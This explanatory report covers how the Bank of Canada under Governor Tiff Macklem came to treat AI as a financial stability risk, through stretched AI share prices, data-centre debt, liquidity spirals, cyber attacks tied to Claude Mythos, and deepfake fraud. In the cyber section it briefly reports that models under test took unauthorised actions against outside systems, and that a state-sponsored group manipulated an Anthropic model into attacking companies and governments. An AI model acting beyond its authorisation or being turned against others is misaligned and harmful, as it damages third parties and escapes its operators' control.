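# Tiff Macklem and the Bank of Canada on AI risks to financial stability

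## What the Bank of Canada does for financial stability, and when AI entered its warnings

Tiff Macklem is the tenth Governor of the Bank of Canada. He took office in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 November 2026, the Bank of Canada (2026) announced that he will not seek a second term and will leave when his seven-year term ends on 2 June 2027.

Besides setting interest rates, the Bank of Canada works on financial stability, which means the ability of the financial system to keep lending, trading and making payments under stress. Artificial intelligence became part of that work in the later years of Macklem's term. The Bank came to worry that investors had paid too much for AI companies, that criminals could use AI to attack banks, and that financial firms might rely on the same few AI models and go wrong at the same time. AI is absent from the Bank's yearly stability reports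 for 2024 and 2025 but is one of three key risks in the 2026 report.

### The Bank and the bank supervisor

In an opening statement to reporters on 9 May 2024, Macklem said that preserving financial stability is part of the Bank of Canada's mandate. He said a stable system lets people borrow and manage their savings in bad times as well as good, and reduces how often the authorities have to step in.

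The Bank studies the financial system and publishes the risks it finds. In a crisis, it lends Canadian dollars when banks or bond markets run short of cash. It also oversees the payment systems that move money between banks.

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), a federal body separate from the Bank of Canada, supervises banks and insurers. OSFI can impose requirements on banks. For example, it sets the domestic stability buffer, an extra layer of capital (money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses) that the largest banks build up in good times. The Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report* of May 2025 noted that OSFI had raised this buffer in 2022 and 2023 and had since kept it at 3.5%, near the top of its 0% to 4% range. In a downturn, OSFI can lower the requirement, which gives banks more room to keep lending.

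So when the Bank warns about how banks use AI, it is largely asking others to act. It also has a less complete view of hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and other non-banks, some of which report much less to regulators. Non-banks held $12.8 trillion of assets in Canada at the end of 2023, compared with $7.4 trillion for banks.

### What a stability report is for

The Financial Stability Report (FSR) is the Bank of Canada's yearly assessment of how well the financial system could withstand trouble. It was called the Financial System Review until 2024. The 2024 *Financial Stability Report* attributes the new name to a change in method, with more attention to the links between sectors and to what households, banks and funds were doing to protect themselves. Macklem told reporters that the new name made the report's purpose clear.

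The Governing Council, the Bank's policy committee, writes the FSR. It had six members in 2024 and seven in 2025, including Macklem. An FSR therefore carries his name but is not his personal view, and his own words have to come from his speeches, press conferences and opening statements.

In an FSR, the Council assumes that some bad event has happened and works out how far the damage could spread. Senior Deputy Governor Carolyn Rogers said in an opening statement in May 2026 that the report is not a forecast and does not guide interest-rate decisions. The Bank publishes its forecasts separately, in the Monetary Policy Report.

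In the 2025 report, for example, Bank staff calculated how a hypothetical recession would affect Canada's six largest banks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was reviewing Canada's financial system, designed the scenario. The recession lasts seven quarters, output falls by 5.1%, unemployment peaks at 9.2%, share prices drop 36% and house prices drop 26%. The banks' capital would fall enough to use up part of OSFI's buffer but would stay well above the regulatory minimum. The Council said explicitly that the scenario was not a forecast. Similarly, when the Council listed AI as a key risk in 2026, it did not say that it expected an AI crash.

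All this rests on a distinction between a vulnerability, which is an existing weakness such as high debt, and a shock, which is the event that sets off losses. Hedge funds are an example of how the two combine. They buy government bonds largely with money borrowed through repo, in which a fund sells bonds to a bank for cash and agrees to buy them back later at a set price. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $5 million of its own money and $95 million of borrowed money. When markets are calm, this does no harm and helps the government sell its debt.

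Now suppose a shock cuts bond prices by 2%. The bonds are worth $98 million, the debt is still $95 million, and the fund's own stake has shrunk from $5 million to $3 million. If its lenders still require a stake of 5%, $3 million supports only $60 million of bonds, so the fund has to sell $38 million worth, more than a third of what it owns. When many funds do this at once, prices fall again, which shrinks their stakes further and forces more sales in a loop called a liquidity spiral.

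Something like this may have happened in April 2025. After the United States announced large tariffs, the prices of its government bonds fell and their yields jumped, at a time when investors would normally have been buying them for safety. The Council thought hedge funds may have contributed by unwinding bets made with borrowed money. Canada's bond market moved less, but it has the same weakness. About 70% of hedge funds' repo borrowing in Canada falls due within a week, so their lenders can withdraw quickly.

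### Macklem on AI in 2024

Macklem did not mention AI in his opening statement of 9 May 2024. He talked mainly about households and businesses that were still adjusting to higher interest rates. He also warned that the prices of some financial assets looked stretched, meaning high relative to earnings or historical norms. A sharp fall could put the whole system under stress, he said, and the growing use of borrowed money outside the banks could worsen the effects.

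The full report does not mention AI. The Council attributed the high prices to investors who expected central banks to cut interest rates soon. It thought that prices could fall if those expectations changed, if the economy weakened or if governments issued much more debt.

The lack of a warning about AI and cyber attacks in the 2024 FSR is weak evidence about how worried the Bank was, because Macklem told reporters that the report would concentrate on risks that develop along with the economy. Operational risks such as cyber attacks would normally go on the Financial System Hub, a section of the Bank's website, and would enter the report only after major developments. Cyber attacks had therefore met the condition Macklem described when they appeared among the report's main messages two years later.

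Macklem gave his first speech on AI four months after that press conference, on 20 September 2024, at a Toronto conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Most of the speech, *Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banking*, concerns productivity, jobs and prices. Macklem saw a large potential benefit, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise productivity in the United States by 9% over ten years. He calculated that a similar gain in Canada would add roughly $4,000 a year to average income per person. He also cited economists who expect far less, and told his audience to "be wary of anyone who claims to know where AI will take us."

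He gave financial stability two short paragraphs. Banks were investing in AI to serve customers, comply with rules and judge which borrowers would repay, and he said this should, in principle, make the financial system more stable. But he warned that many financial firms might come to depend on a handful of outside suppliers, so a failure at one supplier would quickly affect all its customers. The models' predictions can also get worse without warning, and the models can produce falsehoods or treat people unfairly. Because AI speeds everything up, it could also intensify runs, in which investors or depositors all rush to get their money out, and herding, in which many firms make the same trade at the same time.

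These mechanisms are sensible, but Macklem gave no figures for them and did not say how likely they were. He raised them as material for "what if" scenarios like those the Bank runs in its FSRs.

Macklem's omissions also help date the Bank's later concerns. He mentioned the rise in share prices alongside the AI investment boom, but in a passage about inflation, where he said that richer shareholders spend more and so push up demand. He did not connect the rise to the stretched prices he had warned of in May. He also said that malicious users of AI could reduce the economic gains, but he did not mention attacks on banks. Of the AI risks that the Bank would later write about, Macklem started with the financial industry's own use of the technology.

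In a footnote, he added that bigger risks exist outside a central bank's field. He called on computer scientists, ethicists, businesses and governments to keep AI under human control and make sure its values match ours, but he did not develop the point.

### From the trade war to the 2026 report

By the next FSR, US tariffs had displaced most other subjects. In *Opening Statement*, delivered on 8 May, Macklem and Rogers (2025) called a long trade war the greatest threat to the Canadian economy. They feared market turmoil at first. Later, if enough people lost their jobs and stopped paying their debts, banks might lend less and deepen the slump. Neither mentioned AI in these prepared remarks, and the Council left it out of the full report.

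The Council noticed that shares were still expensive. Even after the upheaval of April 2025, the equity risk premium (the extra return investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government bonds) was below its long-run average. But the trigger the Council had in mind was a worse trade war. The financial firms that answered the Bank's survey that year also named a trade war most often as something that could set off a severe fall in markets, followed by geopolitical tensions.

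Macklem spoke about AI again at a press conference on 29 October 2025. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada governor says AI could be both good and bad* (2025), he said AI might do for commerce and living standards what computers and the internet had done. He also said it could eliminate many existing jobs, and that businesses were adopting it faster than they had earlier technologies. These remarks were about the economy as a whole, and mostly repeated the balanced view he had given in Toronto a year earlier.

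The shift towards financial risk became visible in the spring of 2026. In April Macklem commented on Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had raised fears of cyber attacks. On 13 May Michelle Alexopoulos, an external deputy governor of the Bank of Canada and a member of its Governing Council, gave a speech titled *AI is knocking*. To show how much had changed since Macklem's Toronto speech, Alexopoulos noted that AI-related investment by the top US technology firms had doubled from about US$200 billion in 2024 to about US$400 billion in 2025. Most of the speech was optimistic and dealt with productivity and jobs, but it included concerns that investors were overvaluing AI shares and that AI would make sophisticated cyber attacks easier.

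The FSR followed on 28 May 2026 and was the first of the three to name AI as a key risk. Rogers and Deputy Governor Toni Gravelle presented it in Macklem's place. Mukherjee and Ljunggren reported for Reuters that he normally presents the report but was away on an urgent personal matter.

Rogers told the press that new risks were emerging, "particularly from artificial intelligence", after discussing tariffs and the war in the Middle East. She cited disruption in some industries, overinvestment, and cyber attacks that AI could make faster, larger and more sophisticated, but also said that AI should raise productivity over time. Her list has almost nothing in common with Macklem's from 2024. She left out shared suppliers, unreliable models and herding, which Canadian authorities had been discussing with the industry in workshops during 2025. Given his seat on the Council, there is no reason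 to think Macklem disagreed with any of this, but the quotations from that day are from Rogers and Gravelle. If the Bank publishes in May as usual, Macklem will still be in office for the 2027 report.

### Macklem at the IMF meetings

The closest thing to a recent statement of Macklem's own position comes from the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. On 16 October 2026 he sat on a panel there about AI and the world economy with Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work. AFP's *AI’s Promise vs Peril* (2026) quotes Macklem as saying that day that AI "is everywhere in the global economy".

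In *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Macklem compared AI with the opening of world trade, which made the world richer overall while many millions of people lost their livelihoods. He expected AI to bring an overall benefit too, but with winners and losers, and warned of a backlash if governments did not help the losers.

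Georgieva sounded more worried. She likened AI to a Formula 1 race with no barriers to protect the spectators, and said that without safeguards the risks might exceed the opportunities. Clark answered that it was worse, more like Formula 1 at night in cars that might not have brakes. They disagreed somewhat about the remedy. According to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026), Georgieva considered self-regulation by the industry appropriate, with input from society and the main AI countries, because governments are badly placed to oversee something that changes so quickly. Clark, whose company would have to obey the rules, did not want safety testing to be entirely voluntary and supported regulation by the countries that produce AI.

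Central Banking's *Georgieva* (2026) described Georgieva as ambivalent, Macklem as showing "cautious optimism" and Anthropic's policy chief, Clark, as bullish. That description fits Macklem well enough but Clark only in part. Clark was confident that the world could get AI under control if it took the problem seriously, but he described the danger in starker terms than Georgieva did.

Macklem's reported comments in Bangkok were about workers. The financial warnings that week came from the IMF, which had said on the Tuesday that an end to the AI investment boom could threaten both growth and financial stability. A week earlier, Harvard economist Dani Rodrik had told Reuters that many workers could lose their jobs if AI delivers the productivity gains people hope for, and that investment in data centres could end in a costly financial correction if it doesn't. He did not think anyone knew yet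 which crisis to prepare for.

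## AI company shares and data-centre debt: the risk of a sharp fall in prices

In May 2024 Macklem warned of stretched prices without mentioning AI. He linked the two at a press conference on 29 October 2025. Carmichael (2025), in *AI-fueled stock valuations ‘look stretched’*, reported for the Canadian news site The Logic that Macklem described the AI boom as "in full flight". Macklem said that if investors changed their minds about the payoff, there could be "a sharp revaluation downwards", with some consequences for the economy.

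Macklem wasn't predicting a crash. Rogers said that bubbly stock markets had come up in the latest interest-rate deliberations, and that the Bank was watching like everyone else and "hoping that it doesn't turn into a financial stability risk." According to Advisor.ca's *BoC’s Macklem says AI could bring both economic benefit and harm*, the Bank said in its Monetary Policy Report that month that a major reassessment of AI's performance could bring share prices down sharply, shake consumers' confidence in the United States and Canada, and cause a widespread downturn. About seven months later, the Governing Council made AI a key risk in the 2026 FSR.

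### Expensive shares, a few large companies and growing debt

The Council begins its argument in the 2026 FSR with high asset prices. The Bank of Canada compared the equity risk premium in May 2026 with its levels since June 2008. For the TSX, Canada's main share index, the premium was in the second-lowest percentile, meaning it had been lower only about 2% of the time. For the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, it was in the fifth-lowest. Corporate bonds were expensive too. The extra interest that financially solid companies pay compared with governments was in the lowest percentile in both countries.

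These rankings are a bit less alarming than they sound, because the data start in 2008 and leave out the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, when investors paid extreme prices for internet companies. AI also can't be the only reason that shares are expensive, since the premium was lower in Canada even though the AI giants are mostly American.

AI matters more for the next step, concentration. A handful of technology companies investing heavily in AI make up a growing share of the stock market. A Bank chart shows that information technology's share of the S&P 500 is now close to its dot-com peak. The chart doesn't give the figure, but the peak was roughly a third of the index. The real concentration is probably higher, because index compilers class Amazon as a retailer and in 2018 moved the owners of Google and Facebook out of information technology.

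If one sector makes up a third of an index and its shares fall 30%, the index falls 10%, even if every other share holds its price. Someone who bought the whole index to spread their risk would lose a tenth of their money because of one industry.

Large technology companies are also increasingly borrowing to build data centres. By May, technology companies had issued over 18% of the investment-grade bonds sold in the United States in 2026, their highest share in at least 16 years. A company that builds from its own profits can absorb a bad investment by earning less for a while, but a company that borrows owes interest even if the data centre makes no money. If the investment fails badly enough, lenders lose money as well as shareholders.

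The Council thought that if earnings fell short of expectations at even a few of these companies, AI-related shares and debt could both drop sharply. A small shortfall could be enough. For example, suppose investors expect a hypothetical company to earn $4 per share next year and pay 25 times that, or $100, for a share. If the company earns only $3.60, 10% less than expected, and disappointed investors will then pay only 20 times earnings, the share price falls 28%, to $72.

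### Whether earnings justify the prices

The obvious objection is that investors are paying for real profits. The Bank of Canada reported that expected earnings growth for 2026 was well above historical averages, at 17% for the S&P 500 and 25% for the TSX. In the example above, three years of 17% growth would lift earnings from $4 to about $6.40 a share. The $100 price would then be less than 16 times earnings, which isn't especially expensive. If AI really does raise productivity for a decade, past norms are a poor guide to what the companies that make it are worth.

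The Council looked at the forward earnings yield, which is the next year's expected earnings divided by the share price (4% in the example). Over the 12 months to May 2026, the yield fell for both indexes because prices rose faster than expected earnings did. Better earnings prospects therefore explain only some of the rise in prices, and investors were also accepting less compensation for the risk of being wrong.

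The figures support the claim that prices leave little room for disappointment, but they don't prove that the shares are overpriced. The yield is based only on profits expected over the next year, and much of the case for AI depends on later profits.

AI company shares could fall even if the technology succeeds. Competition could pass most of the gains on to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, leaving the companies that built the data centres with modest profits. Carmichael pointed out that in earlier technological revolutions, living standards improved after a painful stock market crash, which came when early returns fell short of unrealistic hopes.

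### How losses could spread to other markets

A fall in share prices makes people poorer, but it isn't a financial crisis by itself. The Council was more concerned about how investment funds would respond. Funds that had invested with borrowed money would face margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash when the assets behind a loan lose value. Investors would also ask the funds for their money back. To raise cash quickly, funds would sell whatever they could, including government bonds. A cyber attack could start the same chain of events, and trading systems that all react alike could speed it up.

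Hedge funds buy government bonds largely with borrowed money, so even a small fall in prices can force them to sell. For example, a fund might hold $100 of bonds, with $5 of its own money and $95 borrowed. A 1% fall in bond prices would cost it $1, leaving it with $99 of bonds and $4 of its own money. If its lenders still allow holdings of 20 times its own money, it can keep only $80 of bonds and has to sell the other $19.

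Suppose that many funds are doing this, and their sales push prices down by another 1%. The fund loses 80 cents of its remaining $4, can support only $64 of bonds, and has to sell another $15.20. In this liquidity spiral, which the Council worries about, two price falls of 1% have cost the fund more than a third of its own money and forced it to sell $34.20 of bonds.

According to the Bank of Canada, hedge funds, pension funds and other asset managers had about $300 billion of repo borrowing in Canada in May 2026, roughly double the amount five years earlier. Hedge funds also bought over 40% of the government bonds sold at auction.

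But the step from AI shares to government bonds is the most doubtful part of the argument. When shares crash, investors usually buy government bonds, which pushes bond prices up, so the fund in the example would make money. The spiral would start only if bonds fell along with shares.

The Council gave reasons to think this could happen. Bond and share prices have increasingly moved in the same direction, and at the start of the war in the Middle East some hedge funds sold government bonds quickly, which briefly strained bond markets. But that war raised oil prices, and with them the interest rates investors expected, which lowers bond prices. A crash in AI shares would more likely lower expected interest rates. The bond-market trouble of April 2025 followed a tariff announcement, so it isn't a close precedent either.

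The Bank can also lend cash against securities when markets are under severe stress, and it has widened eligibility for this facility to include certain non-banks. A fund that can borrow from the central bank has less need to sell its bonds when prices are falling.

### Software shares and private credit

A small spillover of this kind happened in early 2026, though it began with the opposite fear. Shares of some software companies fell because investors expected AI to work well enough to take customers away from existing software.

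The trouble then spread to private credit, which consists of privately negotiated loans from non-banks, often to medium-sized businesses. Investors demanded much higher interest on loans to heavily indebted software companies and pulled money out of private credit funds that had lent to the sector. Several prominent bankruptcies among US companies financed by private credit had already raised doubts about how carefully the funds chose their borrowers.

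Private credit is prone to this because outsiders can see little of it. The loans rarely trade, so there is often no market price to check a fund's valuation against. Investors who can't tell which funds hold the bad loans may assume that many do. Debt can also build up at several levels, with the business, the fund and the fund's investors all borrowing.

Banks lend to these funds but are well protected against losses. The Bank of Canada cited research that puts investors' own money at about 65% to 80% of a typical fund's assets. If a fund has $100 of loans and $70 of that is its investors' money, the loans can lose $70 before the fund's bank loses anything. Bank shares may still fall before then. The Council also cited an analysis published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which the shares of banks with more exposure to non-banks did worse during the recent stress. How the stress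 spread to them is still uncertain.

The Council called Canada's direct exposure manageable, mainly because most private lending happens outside Canada. Canadian pension funds and life insurers do make private loans, but they often lend directly to businesses, which gives them a clearer view of the borrower and more control than they would have through somebody else's fund. They also invest for the long term and tend not to rely on short-term borrowing, so they are less likely to have to sell during a market panic.

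This argument is reasonable on direct losses, but it is less complete on indirect ones. Worried global investors could pull back from related debt markets, making borrowing more expensive for everyone, including Canadians. The Council acknowledged this risk and said it would keep watching it. So far, the software episode supports both views, because news about AI spread from share prices to credit markets within months but did not cause broader financial stress.

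### How well the banks would cope

The Council's reassurance about banks is based largely on stress tests, and neither of the last two simulated an AI crash. For the 2026 test, Bank staff assumed that oil stays at around US$100 a barrel for at least three years and that inflation keeps interest rates high. They added a spike in financial stress across Canadian and US markets, which lasts several months and then fades as it did after past crises such as the one in 2008–09. The 2025 test used the IMF's recession scenario, which includes a large fall in share prices.

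| | 2025 test (IMF scenario) | 2026 test (oil shock with financial stress) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 5.1% | about 1% |
| Unemployment | peaks at 9.2% | rises to around 10% |
| Fall in house prices | 26% | about 25% |
| Fall in share prices | 36% | some fall, size not stated |
| Large banks' capital | falls into OSFI's buffer, stays well above the minimum | no reduction |

In the 2026 test, banks' credit losses rise to slightly more than 1% of their loans, which is higher than in the global financial crisis but lower than in the recessions of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The banks cover the losses with money they have already set aside and part of their current income, so their capital doesn't fall.

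The oil scenario may be harsher for borrowers than an AI crash. High inflation stops the central bank from cutting interest rates, whereas a crash in share prices would tend to weaken spending and inflation, making cuts easier.

The stress test probably understates the damage to markets. The Bank of Canada did not explicitly model liquidity spirals, which the Council said could make the damage worse than the test suggests. The Council also said that a severe and prolonged disruption in funding markets would be challenging for Canadian banks, which rely on those markets as well as on deposits. Some of the banks' current strength comes from the boom. Higher revenue from capital markets helped raise their profits over the past year, and that revenue would probably shrink in a crash.

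The 2025 test is closer to the case in question. The Bank of Canada compared the test's 36% fall in share prices with the falls in earlier Canadian recessions, which were 20% (1990–91), 40% (2008–09) and 22% (2020). The fall is therefore severe, but smaller than that of 2008–09. The scenario also includes a recession longer than any of those three. In the test, the large banks kept enough capital to continue lending, which is the best evidence in either report that a fall in AI shares would not, on its own, cause them to fail.

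But the test is evidence about solvency, meaning whether losses would use up a bank's capital. Banks and funds can also get into trouble by running out of cash, and the test does not show how the hedge funds in the bond market would fare. Households would also have less to fall back on. By May 2026, Canadian house prices were about 20% below their 2022 peak, and recent gains in household wealth had come mainly from financial assets, helped by the strong stock market.

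### Macklem's Paris speech and the autumn of 2026

In *Global imbalances, growth and stability*, a speech to a business audience in Paris on 23 June, Macklem (2026) suggested that foreign savings, as well as enthusiasm for AI, may be pushing up AI share prices. Americans save less than they invest, while China and Europe save more than they invest, so foreign savings flow into the United States. When such flows go mostly one way, they can fuel bubbles, as they did before the global financial crisis, and Macklem said that "we may be seeing it again with the AI boom."

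He said only that there may be a bubble, but "bubble" is a stronger word than the Council's "stretched". The speech was mainly about trade and capital flows. AI was a small part of it, and he gave no figures for AI shares or debt. He said investors could put the incoming money into the wrong things, inflating the prices of shares and debt and "setting the stage for a painful correction", or the money could suddenly leave. He said Canada isn't a cause of these imbalances but "could be sideswiped".

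Macklem called for stress tests that reflect how fast and interconnected the financial system has become, and for authorities to share the results with the private sector. The stress test that the Bank of Canada had published in May left out fast, self-reinforcing selling, which such a test would need to include.

Borrowing continued to grow after May. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) put expected AI-linked borrowing for 2026 at more than $800 billion. As a rough comparison, Alexopoulos had given a figure of about US$400 billion for the top US technology firms' AI-related investment in all of 2025, though the two figures don't cover the same companies. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 10 November that disappointing returns on AI could trigger a large fall in share prices. She added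 that complicated financing arrangements make it harder to judge whether the other side of a deal will be able to pay.

Other central bankers gave similar warnings that month. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, saw a risk if profits are disappointing or late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits are a particular problem for companies that have borrowed, because they owe interest in the meantime. But Bailey also said that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected. In The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026), Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank, warned that investment funds in the euro area had greatly increased their holdings of AI shares and debt, which exposes households that save through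 these funds to a fall in prices. These officials watch the same markets and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Macklem was more guarded in his first interview after announcing his retirement, and did not repeat the suggestion of a bubble. He said AI shares are volatile "because it's hard to value something we've never had before" (Carmichael, 2026, *Macklem steels the Bank of Canada for a more shock-prone world*). Shares that are hard to value could be too cheap as well as too expensive. The same column describes a Canadian economy with weak growth and uncomfortably high inflation. If AI shares crashed in those conditions, the Bank would have less freedom to cut interest rates than in an ordinary downturn, at least until inflation came down.

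## Claude Mythos, cyber attacks and fraud

A cyber attack on the financial system could start the same rush for cash as a fall in AI shares. Central banks had worried about such attacks for years, but the worry became urgent in April 2026 because of the AI model Claude Mythos.

### The alarm over Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that can quickly find software flaws that people have overlooked for years and work out how to exploit them. *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Mythos had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let large technology companies and the US bank JPMorgan Chase use Mythos to look for flaws in their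 own products.

The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

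Canada followed on Friday 10 April with a meeting of the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, a partnership of public authorities and private firms that the Bank of Canada leads. Its members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the federal finance department and OSFI. The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) cited a person familiar with the talks as saying that executives met to share information and were not dealing with an active or imminent attack. A Bank spokesperson also said the purpose was to share information, and mentioned no decisions. OSFI said it had no plans to change its guidelines in the short term.

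Macklem's first reported comments on Mythos came a week later, on 17 April, in a call with reporters during the IMF's spring meetings in Washington. Narcity's *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* gives the fullest account. Macklem said people at the meetings had discussed the model a fair amount, and confirmed he had spoken to Powell about the American approach. He said policy-makers and financial firms were still in "early discussions" about what Mythos meant for the financial system, and added, "I don't think anybody knows the full implications at this point."

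He expected later models to raise the same problem as Mythos. "The world's moving quickly," he said. "We need to keep up." He said these models' ability to expose and exploit flaws "puts a premium" on strong cyber security, and that the world would have to "come to grips" with managing the problem on an ongoing basis.

Macklem did not estimate how likely a serious attack was and announced no new measures. But he went much further than in his 2024 Toronto speech, which did not mention attacks on banks. Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne, who was also in Washington, called Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies.

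### Faster attacks and hurried repairs

Six weeks later, the Governing Council's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (Bank of Canada, 2026) included cyber attacks among the main AI risks, although the Bank had normally covered such operational risks on its website instead. The Council couldn't use its yearly industry survey to judge the reaction to Mythos, because the Bank had collected the 54 responses between 23 February and 13 March, before Anthropic previewed the model (Bank of Canada, 2026).

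The Council's reasoning starts with how quickly attackers can exploit software flaws compared with how quickly banks can fix them. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the supplier writes a fix, and then every bank that uses the program has to test and install it. Suppose a bank needs 30 days to do this and attackers need 60 days to learn how to exploit the flaw. The bank finishes a month before they can attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days and the bank still needs 30, they have 25 days in which they could get in. Banks also run some of the oldest software of any industry, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, and old systems are often hard to update.

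Banks can respond by updating faster, but the Council warned that more frequent and hurried updates could also cause failures. Suppose one update in 500 causes a serious outage. A bank that installs 50 updates a year will have such an outage about once a decade. If it has to install 500 a year, it will have about one a year, and probably more if it also cuts back on testing.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, though no attacker was involved. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the final report on the workshops that Canadian authorities held with the industry in 2025, cites an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

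OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin for banks and insurers, made the same point about outages and suggested ways to ease the trade-off. Firms can divide their networks into separate parts, so that an intruder who gets into one can't reach the rest, and restrict access to a vulnerable system until a fix is ready. Because these measures give firms more time to fix a system, they are especially useful for old ones.

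They help less when the flaw is in something many firms share. OSFI warned of nearly simultaneous attacks on institutions that still look for flaws and install fixes on a fixed schedule. Their suppliers might struggle to keep services running while repairing flaws continuously. The Council thought an attack on a shared system could interrupt banking services, expose confidential data or force trading and payments platforms offline.

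### An attack on a payments supplier

Suppose a company processes payments for ten Canadian banks, and intruders break into its systems through a flaw it hasn't fixed. The company shuts its platform down to limit the damage, and can't restart it until it knows which records the intruders changed. Wages don't arrive and shops can't pay their suppliers. For the first few hours this is mostly a nuisance, because the payments are only delayed.

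The banks can run short of cash even if they have made no bad loans. Suppose a bank owes $1 billion that day through other channels and expects to receive $900 million through the platform. Normally it needs only $100 million of its own cash to cover the difference. With the incoming money stuck, it needs the full $1 billion.

A bank that doesn't know when the platform will return has good reason to hold on to its cash. It might stop renewing its repo loans to hedge funds, which would then have to find another lender or sell government bonds. If several banks did this at once, the sales could start a liquidity spiral in a market unconnected to the supplier.

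The Bank of Canada could interrupt this chain by lending banks cash against their securities, which would probably be enough for an outage of a day or two. But it can't repair the supplier's records. If nobody can tell who has paid whom, banks may become reluctant to deal with each other even when they have plenty of cash.

Much depends on how long the outage lasts, which the Council didn't estimate. The stress tests don't help much either, because the Bank didn't simulate a cyber attack in 2025 or 2026, and extra capital wouldn't get a payments platform running again anyway.

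Attackers could also use the same method on several institutions before the others learned of it and adapted. FIFAI II participants said that firms and authorities already exchange information about threats, but that removing identifying details causes delays. Privacy rules and competition between banks also limit what they share. Participants thought that existing crisis plans might be too slow for such attacks, and that the CrowdStrike outage had exposed a gap between written plans and practical readiness.

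### Defenders with the same tools

The case against alarm is that banks can use AI too. In *When machines attack*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, Yong (2026) called the new models a "game changer" for attackers but also saw significant opportunities for defenders, who can find flaws, detect intruders and respond to incidents faster. Attackers can't use a flaw once the supplier has fixed it and customers have installed the fix, so in the long run better tools for finding flaws might well help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos for a similar reason.

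In the short run, defenders need access to the tools and enough staff to act on what they find. By mid-April, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing Mythos internally. GDN Online reported in July that Canada's federal government had access through Project Glasswing, but that it was unclear which Canadian banks, if any, did. Bruce Ross, head of AI at Royal Bank of Canada, said in June that the industry was building its own AI defences.

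On 22 April an industry group convened by the Bank of England concluded that British financial firms were "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This is fairly weak reassurance, because the firms were assessing themselves only two weeks after the preview.

By the end of August, Andrew Bailey was much less relaxed. He runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 countries. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes his letter to finance ministers and central bankers, in which he also urged firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once. By then, models under test at several AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had taken unauthorised actions against outside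 systems, so attacks no longer required a human with bad intentions.

British firms that were ready for ordinary attacks in April could still be unprepared for the simultaneous failures that Bailey had in mind. They also have to keep up with software updates. Martin noted that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that organisations face greater operational risks if they fall behind as updates speed up.

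Attackers were using AI before Anthropic previewed Mythos. As OSFI mentioned in the final FIFAI II report, Anthropic said in 2025 that it had disrupted an operation in which a state-sponsored group manipulated one of its models into autonomously attacking companies and governments. This supports Macklem's view that the problem goes beyond Mythos, and means withholding one model from the public can't be enough.

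AI also reduces the skill and time an attack takes, so there may be more attacks. If a bank's defences stop 99% of serious attempts, 100 attempts a year produce one break-in, while 1,000 produce ten. More attacks can therefore do harm even if none of them uses a new method. One break-in at a supplier that serves many banks may be enough to harm many of them.

There is little evidence of harm in Canada. Neither the Council's passage on AI in the FSR nor OSFI's April and July bulletins cite a Canadian bank or payments system disabled by an AI-assisted attack. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions for 2026, but banks don't always disclose break-ins, and the risk of a rare event can be serious even if it hasn't happened yet.

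AI may also threaten the encryption that protects payments and customer data. In Global News' *If AI cracks encryption*, published on 2 December, experts warned that methods once thought almost impossible to break may become vulnerable to AI sooner than expected. A weakness in a widely used encryption method would be much harder to repair than a flaw in one program, because banks and their suppliers would have to replace the method everywhere.

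### Cloned voices and false identities

Criminals can also use AI to deceive people instead of breaking into computers. The Council left fraud out of its passage on AI risks, but the FIFAI II workshops covered it in some detail. OSFI says the workshop on AI-enhanced financial crime took place in October 2025. The views below are those of speakers and participants from industry, universities and public agencies, and not necessarily those of the Bank or OSFI.

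Participants said AI can produce a convincing imitation of a person, known as a deepfake, from very little material, often taken from social media. A caller with a cloned voice can ask a bank's call centre to reset a password or register a new phone. Some banks identify customers by their voices, but 91% of financial institutions worldwide were reconsidering such checks, according to a 2024 industry survey that participants cited. People without the skill to do this themselves can buy ready-made AI fraud tools.

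Criminals also use AI to create fake identities. Participants described a case in which foreign operatives used them to get remote jobs at North American firms, which gave them access to internal systems and data. Fraud can thus be the first step in a cyber attack, and fixing software flaws doesn't prevent that fraud. Canada, like most countries, has no secure digital identity that everyone uses, so banks have to rely on documents, passwords and calls that AI is getting better at faking.

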